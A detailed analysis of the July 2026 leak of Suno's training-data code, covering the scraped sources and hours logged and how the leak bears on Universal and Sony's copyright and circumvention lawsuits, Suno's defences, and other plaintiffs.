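# How the July 2026 Suno training-data leak bears on the music copyright lawsuits

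## What leaked, and the lawsuits already under way

Suno is an American company whose software generates complete songs, including vocals, from a short written description. Major record companies sued it in federal court in Massachusetts in June 2024, alleging that it had copied their recordings without permission to build that software. Two of them, Universal Music Group and Sony Music Entertainment ("the labels"), are still in the case. In July 2026 the technology news site 404 Media published details of Suno source code that a hacker had stolen in November 2025. In that code, Suno's programmers had listed YouTube Music, the streaming service Deezer and several other services as sources of training audio, and noted how much they had gathered from each.

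Suno is based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and opened a test version of its service in July 2023. MusicRadar's *Suno scraped millions of songs from YouTube, Deezer and stock music libraries* reports that three years later it had over two million paying subscribers and a valuation of $5.4 billion. The service runs on a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, engineers collect recordings along with text that describes them, discard what they do not want, and convert the audio into a form the program can process. They then run the audio through the network and adjust the parameters so that the output comes to resemble real music. In its first formal answer to the record companies, Suno (2024) wrote that it had trained its program on tens of millions of recordings. The model derived statistical patterns from these, such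 as how a drum beat varies from country to hip-hop or how a pop song is usually structured. Suno says the finished model keeps those patterns and holds no library of samples to stitch together. UMG and Sony's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) describes the process more critically, but its technical account is much the same. The lawsuits are about the copies of recordings that this kind of training starts with.

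### The stolen code

Nearly everything public about the leak comes from 404 Media's reading of the files in *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius*, published on 15 July 2026. MusicRadar and other outlets worked from that account. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno scraped YouTube, Deezer to train AI, hacked code reveals*, the hacker, who uses the name ellie.191, claimed to have got in by infecting a Suno employee with Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program that collects logins for code repositories and cloud services. The code appears to date from 2023 and 2024. Suno did not call the leak fake, and a spokesperson said the company had found a "limited security incident" in November 2025 that mainly involved outdated source code. This statement confirms the theft but not every number in the files.

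The hacker also took customer data. Have I Been Pwned's *Suno* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of data breaches, lists over 55 million email addresses and tens of thousands of purchase records, some with names, postal addresses and partial card details.

Two of the files matter most for the lawsuits. One, named "youtube_music", contained a note that Suno had ingested "2,013,545 music clips" as of its last update. The other contained comments on nine datasets and their sizes in hours.

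| Name in the code | Likely source | Hours | Share of total (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ytm_tagged | YouTube Music | 152,162 | 40% |
| youtube_music | YouTube Music | 113,879 | 30% |
| pond5_music | Pond5, a stock music library | 62,117 | 16% |
| imslp | International Music Score Library Project | 19,514 | 5% |
| genius_hq | Genius, a lyrics site | 17,615 | 5% |
| deezer | Deezer | 12,287 | 3% |
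| jamendo | Jamendo, a music licensing platform | 3,726 | 1% |
| freesound | Freesound, a sound library | 410 | under 1% |
| musescore_lyrics | MuseScore, a sheet-music site | 103 | under 1% |

404 Media said only that the data included "at least decades" of music. By our own arithmetic, which is also the source of every derived figure below, the nine sets total about 382,000 hours, or 44 years of continuous listening, if no recording appears in more than one set. That is doubtful for the two largest sets. "Ytm" presumably stands for YouTube Music, and "tagged" suggests audio with descriptive labels attached, so ytm_tagged may well repeat some or all of youtube_music. If the two overlap completely, the total falls to about 268,000 hours, or 31 years. YouTube was the main source either way, with 70% of the hours if there is no overlap and 57% if the overlap is complete.

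If the clip count and the 113,879 hours describe the same set, the average YouTube Music clip ran for about 3.4 minutes, roughly the length of a pop song, so Suno was probably saving whole songs rather than excerpts. The two numbers come from different files and may not date from the same day. At the same average length, all nine sets together would hold fewer than 7 million recordings. Suno had told the court two years earlier that it trained on tens of millions, so the logged hours probably cover only part of its training data. 404 Media also wrote that the files give the scope of "at least some" of the collecting.

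The reported figure for Deezer is 12,287 hours, or about 217,000 songs at 3.4 minutes each. There would be more files if they were short previews, but nothing in the reporting establishes that Suno took millions of tracks from Deezer alone. When 404 Media writes in its opening sentence that Suno took "millions of songs and lyrics from YouTube Music, Deezer, and Genius", it is describing all three sites together.

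Jamendo's lawsuit provides an outside figure to compare with the log. The Luxembourg company sued Suno in the same Massachusetts court on 29 June 2026, about two weeks before the leak became public. According to Music Business Worldwide, it alleges that Suno trained on a dataset of roughly 55,600 tracks licensed only for non-commercial academic use. The 3,726 hours in Suno's code would average about four minutes per track across that dataset. This is about what one would expect if the log and the lawsuit refer to the same collection, but it does not prove that they do.

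Pond5 says that it holds 2.5 million music tracks, and 404 Media inferred that Suno had taken a substantial portion of them. That inference also looks sound, because the logged hours would cover a minute and a half of every track and stock music often runs short, though nobody can calculate the percentage Suno took.

Other parts of the code deal with how Suno collected audio. Suno searched YouTube for a cappella versions of songs, apparently to get isolated vocals. It sent its YouTube requests through proxies from a company called Bright Data, which are relay servers that hide the address a request comes from. 404 Media reported that Suno also used a service called PodcastIndex to list some 420,000 podcasts, each with at least five half-hour episodes, and tried to download about a million hours of them. How much it managed to download is unknown. The full amount would be more than twice the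 audio in all nine sets, but it is mostly speech and has little bearing on the labels' claims.

### What remains unknown

404 Media could not tell from the files how Suno obtained audio from any service other than YouTube. This matters most for Deezer and Pond5 because both, according to Music Business Worldwide, require payment for access. The Genius audio is even harder to explain, since the site publishes lyrics and hosts no songs, although Apple Music subscribers can play tracks through it. The reported details are consistent with the 17,615 hours of "genius_hq" being either audio that Suno captured through the site's player or audio from elsewhere that it paired with lyrics from Genius.

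The published figures are also totals, with no list of titles. A copyright claim has to identify a particular recording and its owner, which can't be done from a total such as "113,879 hours of youtube_music". Major labels don't usually release music through Pond5, Jamendo, Freesound or the score library, so those sets, which make up more than a fifth of the logged hours, probably contain little that belongs to Universal or Sony. The labels' recordings are much more likely to be in the YouTube and Deezer sets.

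The reported files also don't connect a dataset to a model. One comment in the code reads "non-music will be filtered out", so Suno evidently did not plan to use everything it downloaded. The labels allege only that "a portion" of what Suno collected went into training. The code dates from 2023 and 2024 and could have been used for any of the three versions of the model that Suno released in 2024 (v3 in March, v3.5 in May and v4 in November). *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) reports that Suno says it built v6, the version from September 2026, from scratch on licensed music. The stolen code is too old to confirm or refute that.

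### The claims against Suno

A recorded song carries two copyrights. One covers the composition (the notes and words) and usually belongs to a music publisher. The other covers the recorded performance and usually belongs to a record label. Manatt's *Major Labels File Suit Against AI Music Start-Ups for Unlicensed Training*, a law firm's note from the week of the first filing, points out that the record companies sued only over the recordings. They also sued only over the copies Suno made for training. Their complaint gives many examples of Suno songs that resemble famous records, such as Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode", as evidence of what Suno trained on. The companies do not at present claim that the generated songs themselves infringe.

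Suno's main defence is fair use, the rule of US law that permits some copying without a licence. A court decides whether copying was fair by weighing four factors: its purpose, the nature of the original work, how much of the work the copier took, and the effect on the work's market.

In August 2026 the labels added a different kind of claim, under section 1201(a) of the copyright statute. Ordinary copyright law lets the owner control who reproduces a work. Section 1201(a) instead forbids circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a work. Copying an unprotected CD for a friend doesn't involve circumvention, and a person can break the encryption on a film just to watch it, without keeping a copy.

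The labels say that Suno did both at once when it took audio from YouTube. A viewer sees the address of a YouTube page, but the video or song plays from a file at a second address, which YouTube hides with a formula that changes from time to time. The labels call this measure a "rolling cipher". They allege that Suno used two open-source download programs, YT-DL and YT-DLP, to get around it and save permanent files from a service that mostly offers playback. This practice is known as stream ripping. Suno admits that it used YT-DLP to obtain training audio from YouTube but denies that this was unlawful, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026).

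The distinction matters because a defence to one claim may not work against the other. The labels argue that fair use cannot excuse circumvention. If they are right, Suno could persuade the court that training on the recordings was lawful and still lose over how it got them. Suno answers that anyone can already play a YouTube video, so the cipher at most restricts copying and does not control access. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Song Generator Objects to Labels' Request to Add Piracy Claim* (2025), Suno says the labels are conflating "accessing" songs with "copying" them. Both claims allow statutory damages, which the law sets within a range, so a plaintiff need not prove an actual loss. The labels seek up to $150,000 for each recording copied and up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention.

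### The two suits so far

The main steps in the labels' litigation, with the leak in its place among them:

- 24 June 2024: Universal, Sony and Warner Music Group file the first suit, *UMG Recordings v. Suno*, over 560 recordings. The same day they sue Suno's rival Udio in New York.
- September 2025: The labels ask the court for permission to add the circumvention claim.
- 25 November 2025: Warner Music Group and Suno (2025) announce a licensing partnership that also settles Warner's claims. The Warner companies formally leave the case in January 2026.
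- 21 May 2026: Universal and Sony ask to add 61,026 more recordings to the first suit.
- 15 July 2026: 404 Media reports the leak.
- 18 August 2026: Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV allows the circumvention claim and refuses the extra recordings.
- 18 September 2026: The labels file the second suit, over 60,202 recordings. It goes to the same judge.
- 30 October 2026: Suno asks him to pause the second suit until he has ruled on fair use in the first.

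The labels filed a second suit because the judge wanted to keep the first one manageable. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) reports the labels' explanation that they originally named 560 recordings only as examples, because Suno would not say what it had trained on. By the time they could name tens of thousands, the case was two years old. Judge Saylor accepted that the labels may pursue valid claims on any scale, but thought that adding 61,026 works would bring "obvious consequences of complexity and delay", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*. He suggested a separate case, which the labels filed a month later, repeating both the copying claims and the circumvention claim. Suno also faces other plaintiffs, including a group of musicians whose class action, according to Houghton,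 concerns the use of their names, voices and likenesses rather than copyright.

The labels could name those recordings because of discovery, the stage before trial in which each side must hand over relevant evidence and answer the other's written questions. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony seek to add over 61k recordings to Suno lawsuit* reports that the labels' experts spent two full weeks in a secure room at the offices of Suno's lawyers, making a digital fingerprint of every audio file in the training data. Audible Magic, a company that identifies recordings from such fingerprints, then compared them with its database. The labels had the final matches on 15 January 2026, exactly six months before 404 Media published its story. Their evidence came from Suno's audio files, while the public has seen descriptions of code.

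Once discovery ends, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial that a judge may give when the parties don't really dispute the facts that matter. Judge Saylor expects to decide fair use this way, and has written that such a ruling "will likely resolve the predominant issue in this case". The circumvention claim may be harder to decide without a trial. He has said that deciding it will require "a developed factual record" on how YouTube's measure and the download programs work, and that the programs might reach the audio by authorised means.

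As of March 2026, the deadline for motions of this kind was 8 January 2027. After the circumvention claim entered the case, the judge allowed fact-gathering on it until 20 November 2026 and moved the deadline to 22 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). A decision on fair use is therefore unlikely before the second half of 2027.

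## How the labels, Suno and outside observers read the leak

Suno responded to the leak in a statement to 404 Media. Universal, Sony and the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the trade body that coordinates their lawsuit, do not appear to have commented publicly on the stolen code, so their reading must be inferred from what they have told the court about the same conduct. A third reading is that the leak matters mainly to people who cannot yet demand evidence from Suno. No lawyer or scholar seems to have argued this, but it follows fairly directly from the dates in the record.

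### The labels: a rival built on piracy

The labels argue that Suno could have paid for music but chose to take it. UMG and Sony told the court in August 2026 that they license full catalogues to streaming services and to platforms that host users' videos, and have made other deals with social media, fitness and gaming companies. They say Suno never asked for permission, and they quote an early investor to explain why. Antonio Rodriguez of the venture firm Matrix Partners told *Rolling Stone* in 2024 that he probably wouldn't have invested if Suno had started out with label deals, because he thought it needed to build the product "without the constraints". He called lawsuits from the labels "the risk we had to underwrite". The labels take "constraints" to mean the ordinary duty to ask permission. But Rodriguez was speaking as an investor, so his remarks are better evidence of what he expected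 than of what Suno's engineers believed about the law.

The labels add that Suno used their recordings to compete with them, and that its ultimate purpose was "poaching the listeners, fans, and potential licensees" of the music it copied. Suno advertised "radio-quality music" and charges up to $24 a month. It lets paying users release their songs on streaming services, where the songs compete with the labels' records for plays. A business that would once have licensed a record can now generate a soundalike for almost nothing.

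The labels also accuse Suno of hiding what it did. When they confronted the company before suing, it called its training data "confidential business information" and claimed fair use. The labels treat the fair use claim as close to a confession, because Suno wouldn't need that defense if the owners had allowed the copying.

The stolen code fits the labels' account well. The labels first accused Suno of ripping audio from YouTube in September 2025, ten months before the leak became public, and the two largest datasets in the code appear to come from YouTube Music. The use of proxies is also consistent with the labels' description of Suno as "deliberately evasive". The code fits less well with their allegation that "many (if not all)" of the copyrighted recordings in the training data came from YouTube, since other services account for 30% to 43% of the logged hours. But few of those hours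 are likely to be the labels' own music, so the discrepancy does little to weaken their case.

The claim that the leak strengthens the labels' case comes from reporters. 404 Media wrote that the data "confirms" the RIAA's accusation about YouTube. Music Business Worldwide wrote in its headline that the code was "potentially strengthening" the case, but quoted no one from the labels. Law360's *Copyright Law's Nuances Pose Challenges to AI Music Suits* shows that the RIAA was referring to Suno's first answer, in August 2024, when it celebrated a "major concession of facts".

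The labels filed their amended complaint six weeks after the leak became public and did not mention it. For the download tools, they cited Suno's own written answers in discovery. For the scraping more generally, they cited datasets that the International Confederation of Music Publishers, a trade body, had given to *Billboard* in September 2025. The omission does not show that they think the leak worthless, because they seem to have filed much the same text that they had asked permission to file a year earlier. The complaint still valued Suno at about $500 million, though by the summer of 2026 the company was worth more than ten times that. Music Business Worldwide's *Inspired by Anthropic's $1.5B book piracy payout, record labels accuse Suno* (2025) shows that the $500 million figure was already in the September 2025 draft.

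### Suno: old code, known sources, lawful training

Suno's spokesperson told 404 Media that the stolen code was mostly outdated and "no longer in use", in a statement that Music Business Worldwide reprinted. The company said it had already stated in public filings that it trained on "publicly available music files and related metadata" from other people's websites, and that it had filed the training-data disclosure required by California law. Tsai's *Suno Hack and Audio Scraping* quotes another part of the statement, in which Suno says it does not use artist names as a category of training metadata because it wants to help people make new music.

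The dates partly support Suno. In August 2024 it told the court that its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" accessible on the open internet. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI* reports that in May 2025 Suno told the labels it had downloaded audio from YouTube with open-source tools such as YT-DL and YT-DLP. That was six months before the hack and fourteen months before outsiders could read about the code. Suno repeated the admission in a formal pleading on 1 September 2026, naming only YT-DLP.

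But Suno disclosed much less to the public than to its opponents. Its 2024 answer named no source, so a company such as Deezer could not have learned from it that Suno had a dataset called "deezer". Suno also told the court in 2024 that it had gathered its data "abiding by paywalls, password protections, and the like". Music Business Worldwide set that statement beside the two paid services in the code, Deezer and Pond5. This is the only place where the leak raises a question about the accuracy of something Suno told the court. The statement could still be accurate, because Suno might have collected free previews or paid for accounts, and the reported code does not show which.

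The code is outdated, but this helps Suno less than its statement implies, because the code's age matters only for claims about the newer models. The lawsuits concern copies Suno made to build its earlier models, and one would expect to find traces of those copies in code from 2023 and 2024.

Suno's legal argument doesn't depend on keeping its sources secret. In its answer to the amended complaint, Suno (2026) again describes training as extracting statistical patterns and calls it a "back-end technological process, invisible to the public", whose end product doesn't infringe. In its 2024 answer, Suno more bluntly described the training copies as "never seen or heard by anyone", and it presents the labels' case as an attack on those copies alone. If that argument succeeds, a longer or more embarrassing list of inputs won't affect the copying claims. Against the circumvention claim, Suno separately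 argues that YouTube's measure does not control access.

Schwarzkopp (2026) writes in *Suno wehrt sich medial gegen neue Klage der Majors*, a report in the German trade magazine *MusikWoche*, that Suno does not dispute having done what the labels accuse it of and simply thinks it is legal. This is roughly right about the use of YouTube audio, but it overstates what Suno concedes on the other points. Suno denies that resemblances between its songs and famous records prove what it trained on, says it does not know whether the labels own the recordings they are suing over, and has not admitted to bypassing any protection. Schwarzkopp also reports a statement in which Suno called the second suit fundamentally flawed in both fact and law.

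### Suno's other defences

An affirmative defence is a reason why a defendant should win, or pay less, even if the plaintiff proves its facts. Suno's September answer lists thirteen of them. PayAuthors reports that Suno again pleaded fair use in its 20 October answer to the second suit, along with copyright misuse, unclean hands, licence, trivial copying and innocent infringement. US procedure allows a defendant to plead defences that contradict one another, so Suno can claim both that it had a licence and that it didn't need one. Some of the wording is also standard. Music Business Worldwide notes that Suno's rival Udio, which has the same law firm, pleaded fair use and misuse in the same words.

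The defence of *copyright misuse* stops owners from enforcing a copyright while they use it to break antitrust law, extend a monopoly unlawfully or defeat the purposes of copyright. Suno alleges "anticompetitive activities" by the labels without describing any. It explained more of its reasoning in its 2024 answer, where it put the record companies' likely share of the recordings Americans listen to at well over 75%. That figure included Warner, now Suno's partner. TheSpaceLab's *AI Music Startup Suno Hits Back Hard at Record Labels* (2024) quotes Suno's lawyers writing that what the labels "really don't want is competition". The leak does not affect this defence, because code about Suno's downloads contains no evidence of how the labels run their business.

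*Unclean hands* also depends on the labels' conduct, because it denies a court's help to plaintiffs who have themselves acted wrongly in the matter at issue. The leak might help Suno here if the labels had played some part in the theft, but nothing in the reporting connects them with the hacker, who claimed to have had no specific motive. The labels make their own fairness argument, that fair use is an equitable doctrine and Suno cannot invoke it to excuse "conscious stealing". They can cite the proxies in the code to support it.

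*Licence* means that the owner permitted the copying, expressly or through conduct from which a court can infer permission. Suno does not identify the licence it has in mind. The leak makes the defence harder to sustain across all of Suno's sources, because the code lists at least eight and permission to use one library's music does not cover another's. For the labels' recordings, a licence would most likely come through YouTube, but the labels say its terms generally prohibit unauthorised use of its recordings. The proxies don't help Suno either, because a company with permission has less reason to disguise its requests, although scrapers also use proxies to get around limits on how much one address can download.

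*De minimis copying* is copying too slight to count as infringement. Suno appears to have saved about two million whole songs from YouTube Music alone, which is hard to call slight. Suno's best answer is probably that its finished model retains almost nothing of any single recording. But the labels are suing over the copies used in training, and they allege that Suno copied each recording in full.

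The leak most weakens Suno's defence of *innocent infringement*. This defence does not defeat a claim, but if Suno proves that it was unaware its copying infringed and had no reason to believe that it did, the court may reduce statutory damages to $200 a recording. The labels want up to $150,000. Sony's case against Udio, for example, covers 30,117 recordings, and Music Business Worldwide's *Udio continues to argue that its AI training was 'quintessential fair use'* puts the theoretical maximum damages at more than $4.5 billion. At $200 a recording, Udio would owe about $6 million.

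After the leak, Suno can hardly say that it didn't know what it was copying. Its programmers named datasets after the services they came from, kept a running count of clips, and looked for a cappella versions of songs. Suno's remaining claim to innocence is that it knew it was copying commercial music but reasonably believed that fair use allowed it. That belief is not absurd, because in 2023 no US court had yet decided whether training a generative AI model was fair use. The reported code doesn't show what Suno's managers thought about fair use.

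The labels have stronger evidence against a plea of innocence than the leak provides. They say that they post their recordings on YouTube with the name of the copyright owner and the symbol ℗, which marks a copyrighted sound recording. US law gives a plea of innocence no weight if a proper notice appeared on the published copies that the infringer had access to, though a court would have to decide whether a text description beside a stream counts. In May 2024 Sony Music also wrote to about 700 companies forbidding them to train on its music. Dynamoi's *Sony weaponizes 2024 AI opt-out in 61,000-track Suno lawsuit* (2026), a thin source for this, names Suno among the recipients. The letter is irrelevant to anything Suno copied before then, including the recordings used to train v3, which came out that March. Suno would have great difficulty pleading innocence for anything it copied after the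 labels sued in June 2024.

Suno's remaining defences mostly concern who owns the recordings, whether the registrations are valid, who may sue over circumvention and whether the labels sued in time.

### Who gains from the leak

The third reading is that the leaked totals in hours add little to what the labels already had. Well before the story came out, they knew that Suno had downloaded from YouTube, and they had matched their own recordings to its training files. Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future* reports that the labels told the court the 61,026 recordings they tried to add in May were "only a small fraction" of the matches.

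Other rights holders, such as stock-music composers, cannot simply ask to see what the labels' experts found in discovery, but they can cite news articles about the leak. Jamendo, which had already sued for at least $20 million on its own evidence, then found a dataset bearing its name in the published code. A composer who sells through Pond5 now knows that Suno drew heavily on that library, which is a reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove that Suno copied any particular track.

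A news report has had this effect before. 404 Media had earlier reported that the chipmaker Nvidia scraped YouTube for training data, and that article led to a class action against the company in 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide. Within two weeks of the Suno story, Complete Music Update (2026) reported two proposed class actions prompted by the leak, though they concern the theft of users' personal data rather than music.

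The leak helps some claims more than others. The country singer Jason Isbell and several other musicians accuse Suno of exploiting their identifying attributes, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*. A list of datasets measured in hours does little to support that claim. The searches for isolated vocals might help more, since a singer's voice is one of those attributes, but Suno will presumably reply that it kept artist names out of its training metadata.

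This reading assumes that the labels' discovery covered everything in the stolen files, which nobody outside the case can check. The labels' experts examined audio, and audio files alone may not reveal how Suno collected them. If the labels didn't already know about the Bright Data proxies, they learned of them in July, with four months left to question Suno about circumvention. The leak may have been more useful to the labels for suggesting questions than as evidence.

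### Where the readings part

In asking the court to pause the second suit, Suno named three issues that the first may settle, according to PayAuthors. They are fair use, the labels' theory that AI songs harm the market for recordings by flooding it, and the legal status of YouTube's rolling cipher. The leak and Suno's licensing deals add others. The disagreements come down to these questions:

- How much does the leak add to what plaintiffs could already prove? Reporters wrote that it confirms the labels' accusation, while Suno says it had disclosed its use of such music already. On the third reading the answer depends on who is suing.
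- Was the training fair use? Suno sees the extraction of statistical patterns for new music, and the labels see the copying of whole recordings to build a competitor.
- Does it matter to fair use where the copies came from? Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit after judge gives all clear* (2026) suggests that the stream-ripping allegations may make Suno's defence easier to defeat. Suno's lawyers call the circumvention claim a "gambit" to get around fair use.
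- Did Suno break the separate law on bypassing protections when it downloaded from YouTube?
- What are the claims worth, and which side has the stronger hand in settlement talks?
- What does Suno's move to licensed music change? zinstrel, in *What If We're Wrong About Suno?*, expects the new partnerships to put some distance between the company and its disputed origins without erasing its liability. The labels call v6 "the fruit of the same poisoned tree", because they believe that Suno trained it with the help of the older models.

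## How much the leak adds to what plaintiffs could already prove

A label that sues over copying has to prove that it owns a particular recording and that Suno copied it. For the circumvention claim, it must also show how Suno obtained the audio. When 404 Media published its story, the labels already had good evidence on nearly all of these points, and the best of it came from Suno. Musicians and companies outside the case had far less evidence.

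### What the labels had before July 2026

When the record companies first sued, they had little to go on except the songs that Suno's program produced. They prompted it with a decade, a genre, a description of the singer and the lyrics of a famous record, then listened for the record's melody in the result. UMG and Sony list 29 outputs in the style of "Johnny B. Goode", ten that resemble "Rock Around the Clock" and six that contain parts of B.B. King's "The Thrill Is Gone". The shared words prove nothing, since the labels supplied them, and some of the prompts named the artist, but the labels did not supply the tunes. Perhaps their strongest example is a Suno song called "Rains of Castamere", which opens with the audio signature of CashMoneyAP, a producer the prompt hadn't mentioned. Tests like these can show that a model has probably trained on a song, but each covers only one song, and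 they are likely to work best for very famous ones.

Suno's August 2024 answer made much of this detective work unnecessary. Suno said it had trained on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet. It also wrote, as quoted by Music Business Worldwide, that its tens of millions of recordings "presumably included recordings whose rights are owned by the Plaintiffs". That comes close to conceding that Suno copied some of the labels' music, but the labels still had to prove which recordings it copied, and Suno wouldn't tell them.

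In May 2025 Suno told the labels how it had obtained the YouTube audio, naming YT-DL and YT-DLP among its tools. The labels' complaint cites this from Suno's answers to interrogatories, written questions that a party must answer under oath. The cited answer is titled "Third Amended and Supplemental Response", so Suno evidently revised it more than once. A sworn answer is more useful to the labels than a stolen file because they don't have to prove who wrote it or how it reached the court.

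For the last piece, a list of titles, the labels relied on audio fingerprints. A fingerprint is a compact numerical summary of how a recording sounds. A computer can check it against a database of known recordings, normally even if someone has converted the file to another format.

Getting the fingerprints took most of a year. According to Music Business Worldwide, Suno agreed in June 2025 to let the labels' experts fingerprint its training files, then withdrew its consent on 8 July. The two sides had not yet agreed on the next stage, in which the fingerprints would go to Audible Magic for matching. At a hearing on 31 July, Magistrate Judge Paul Levenson was sceptical of Suno's security concerns and suggested a compromise. The parties agreed in October, and the experts began work on 3 November 2025, the same month the hacker stole the code. Audible Magic finished its analysis on 2 January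 2026.

To bring a claim over a matched recording, a label must also show that it owns the recording. Sony's team collected registration certificates, looked up each recording's standard identification code by hand, and compared those codes with the matches. Universal started from lists of works it had asserted in earlier lawsuits, confirmed its rights in them, and consulted the artists' representatives. The labels stopped at 61,026 recordings, which they call a representative subset, and say that Suno trained on "millions" of their recordings.

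At an average of 3.4 minutes per song, the leaked figures imply about 4.9 million recordings across the two YouTube Music datasets and the Deezer dataset, or about 2.9 million if one YouTube set contains the other. If the labels did match millions of their own recordings, then either major-label music filled a large part of those datasets or Suno trained on far more than the leaked files log. The second seems more likely, since Suno admits to training on tens of millions of recordings. In either case, the labels had evidence for individual titles, which the leak does not provide.

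The leak adds almost nothing to the labels' copying claims. It might help more with their circumvention claims, for which they need to know what Suno's engineers did as well as which files they obtained.

### New facts, and who learned them

| Leaked fact | New to the labels? | New to the public? |
|---|---|---|
| Suno trained on music on an enormous scale | No. Suno said so in August 2024 | No |
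| Suno took audio from YouTube | No. Suno told them in May 2025 | The labels had alleged it publicly since September 2025. The leak was the first confirmation from Suno's own files |
| Two datasets apparently came from YouTube Music, one of them with 2,013,545 clips | Probably not in substance, since their experts had fingerprinted the audio | Yes |
| Other datasets bore the names of Deezer, Pond5, Genius and further services | Unclear | Yes, though Jamendo had already accused Suno of using its music |
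| Suno sent YouTube requests through Bright Data's proxies | Unclear. Their August 2026 complaint does not mention it | Yes |
| Suno searched YouTube for a cappella versions of songs | Unclear | Yes |
| Suno tried to download about a million hours of podcasts | Unclear, and of little use to them | Yes |

In their complaint, the labels say Suno's scraping came to light with the *Billboard* disclosures on 2 September 2025, before the July 2026 leak.

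The proxies are probably the most useful item in the table for the labels. Alongside Suno, the labels are suing ten unnamed "John Does", described as people or companies that may have helped with the scraping, including by "providing necessary tools and resources". A company that sold Suno its proxies could fit that description. The labels still had not named any of the ten in their August complaint. They may not have wanted to add a defendant so late in the case.

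Using proxies does not establish circumvention, however, because a proxy hides who is requesting a file, while the rolling cipher hides where the file is. Someone could use a proxy without defeating the cipher, or vice versa. The proxies are more relevant to whether Suno acted wilfully, which affects damages.

The Deezer dataset gives the labels another service to ask about. In their complaint, the labels say that Suno copied recordings from "digital sources like YouTube" and describe no other source in any detail. PayAuthors reports that they cite Deezer in their second suit, but for its finding that AI-generated tracks made up more than half of its new daily uploads in July 2026.

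A month before the leak, outsiders gained one other large source of information. Çıtak (2026) reports that Alex Reisner, a staff writer at *The Atlantic*, published four searchable databases of songs used to train AI music models. One covers 12 million songs, another 9 million, and the remaining two about 100,000 each. Songwriters can search for their names to see whether their work is included. Hypebeast's *Bad Bunny, Taylor Swift Among 21 Million Artists*, whose title should say songs rather than artists, argues that the databases weaken the AI companies' fair-use defence by showing exactly what the companies needed to make commercial clones.

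This goes too far as a claim against Suno. One More Shot AI's *20 Million Songs Exposed in AI Training Data* notes that people have downloaded *The Atlantic*'s four datasets thousands of times, and that little is known about which companies used them. *The Atlantic* supplied titles without tying them to a company. The leak came a month later and ties Suno to sources, but it does not supply titles, and nothing in the reporting shows that Suno used any of the four datasets.

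Suno also points to its California disclosure. Since January 2026, state law has required generative AI developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including the sources or owners of the datasets and whether copyright protects any of the material. If Suno's summary is as general as its statement about the leak, which Music Business Worldwide reprinted, Deezer and Pond5 could not have recognised themselves in it. The leak would then be the first public list naming Suno's sources.

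### Whether a court would accept the stolen code

US law has no general ban on stolen evidence in civil cases. The rule that excludes evidence from illegal searches applies to the government, and nothing suggests that the labels were involved in the hack. But judges have broad power to stop a party from benefiting from theft, and some have used it. In 2016, a federal judge in Missouri barred customers suing over the Ashley Madison data breach from relying on documents hackers had stolen from the dating site, or on news articles that quoted them. Suno could cite that ruling against anyone who quotes 404 Media. Its opponents would reply that the Ashley Madison documents included emails between the company and its lawyers, which are much more sensitive than a script for downloading songs. The ruling does not bind judges in Massachusetts or California.

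The article would be poor evidence at trial because it is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. To prove what the leaked files contain, the labels would also normally have to produce the files or a reliable copy, rather than a reporter's description of them.

The labels would then have to authenticate the leaked files. The standard is low, since a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to conclude that the files are genuine. The hacker goes by a pseudonym and has every reason to avoid testifying, and a reporter may fight a subpoena to protect a source, so Suno's own engineers would be better witnesses. The labels could show one of them a file at a deposition and ask whether Suno wrote it, or compare the stolen version with the one on Suno's systems. Suno's statement about the hack helps too, because a company that says it has "verified"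 the theft of old source code can hardly argue that the code is fake.

Once the plaintiffs authenticate the files, hearsay is a much smaller obstacle. They can use an employee's statement about a matter within his job as the employer's own. A programmer's comment that "non-music will be filtered out" would qualify. A tally that the software produced automatically may not be hearsay, because no person is asserting anything.

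Suno could also object that the code contains trade secrets, but that would probably limit who may see it rather than keep it out of the case. Judges usually order that only lawyers and experts may see such material, and the labels' experts have already examined Suno's training data in a secure room. Taking files directly from the hacker is much riskier than quoting a news story, because it can be unlawful to acquire a trade secret that one knows is stolen.

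Attorney-client privilege is likely to matter even less. It covers confidential communications made for the purpose of legal advice, and a list of datasets is not such a communication. If an engineer had recorded a lawyer's advice about YouTube in a comment, Suno could still try to withhold that comment, since courts generally do not treat theft as giving up the privilege.

The labels could get the same material more easily by asking Suno for it. After 15 July they knew that a file called "youtube_music" existed and could request it by name. Suno said that the old code is "no longer in use", but it has had to preserve relevant evidence since at least June 2024, when the record companies sued, so the code should still exist. If Suno handed it over, the theft would hardly matter and few would dispute where the files came from. The labels had eleven weeks before general fact discovery closed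 on 30 September, and longer for discovery on circumvention. No public filing shows whether they asked.

The labels do not appear to have cited the leak in their second suit either. PayAuthors' summary of that complaint attributes the evidence to discovery, Suno's 2024 answer and the Deezer report, and does not mention stolen code. This would be unsurprising, since the labels' lawyers already had a sworn answer and the audio.

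The rules of evidence are much less of an obstacle when a plaintiff is starting a new case. A complaint has to allege facts that make the claim plausible, and the judge assumes for the moment that they are true. Plaintiffs may allege facts "on information and belief" and look for proof in discovery. So an article that a jury might never see can still help a plaintiff reach discovery.

### Plaintiffs without access to Suno's files

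Several rights holders had sued Suno before the leak became public.

| Plaintiff | Filed | Claim | Use of the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMA, in Munich | January 2025 | Copying of songs in training, in the model and in its output | None, as it came later |
| Tony Justice | 2025, amended 22 September 2025 | Copying and circumvention, as a proposed class action | None, as it came later |
| Poseidon Wave Media | May 2026 | Says that Suno nearly eliminated its licensing revenue | None, as it came later |
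| Jamendo | 29 June 2026 | Training on tracks licensed only for academic use | None, as it came later |
| Gerencia 360 Music | 31 August 2026 | Copying, circumvention and removal of ownership details | Cites 404 Media repeatedly |
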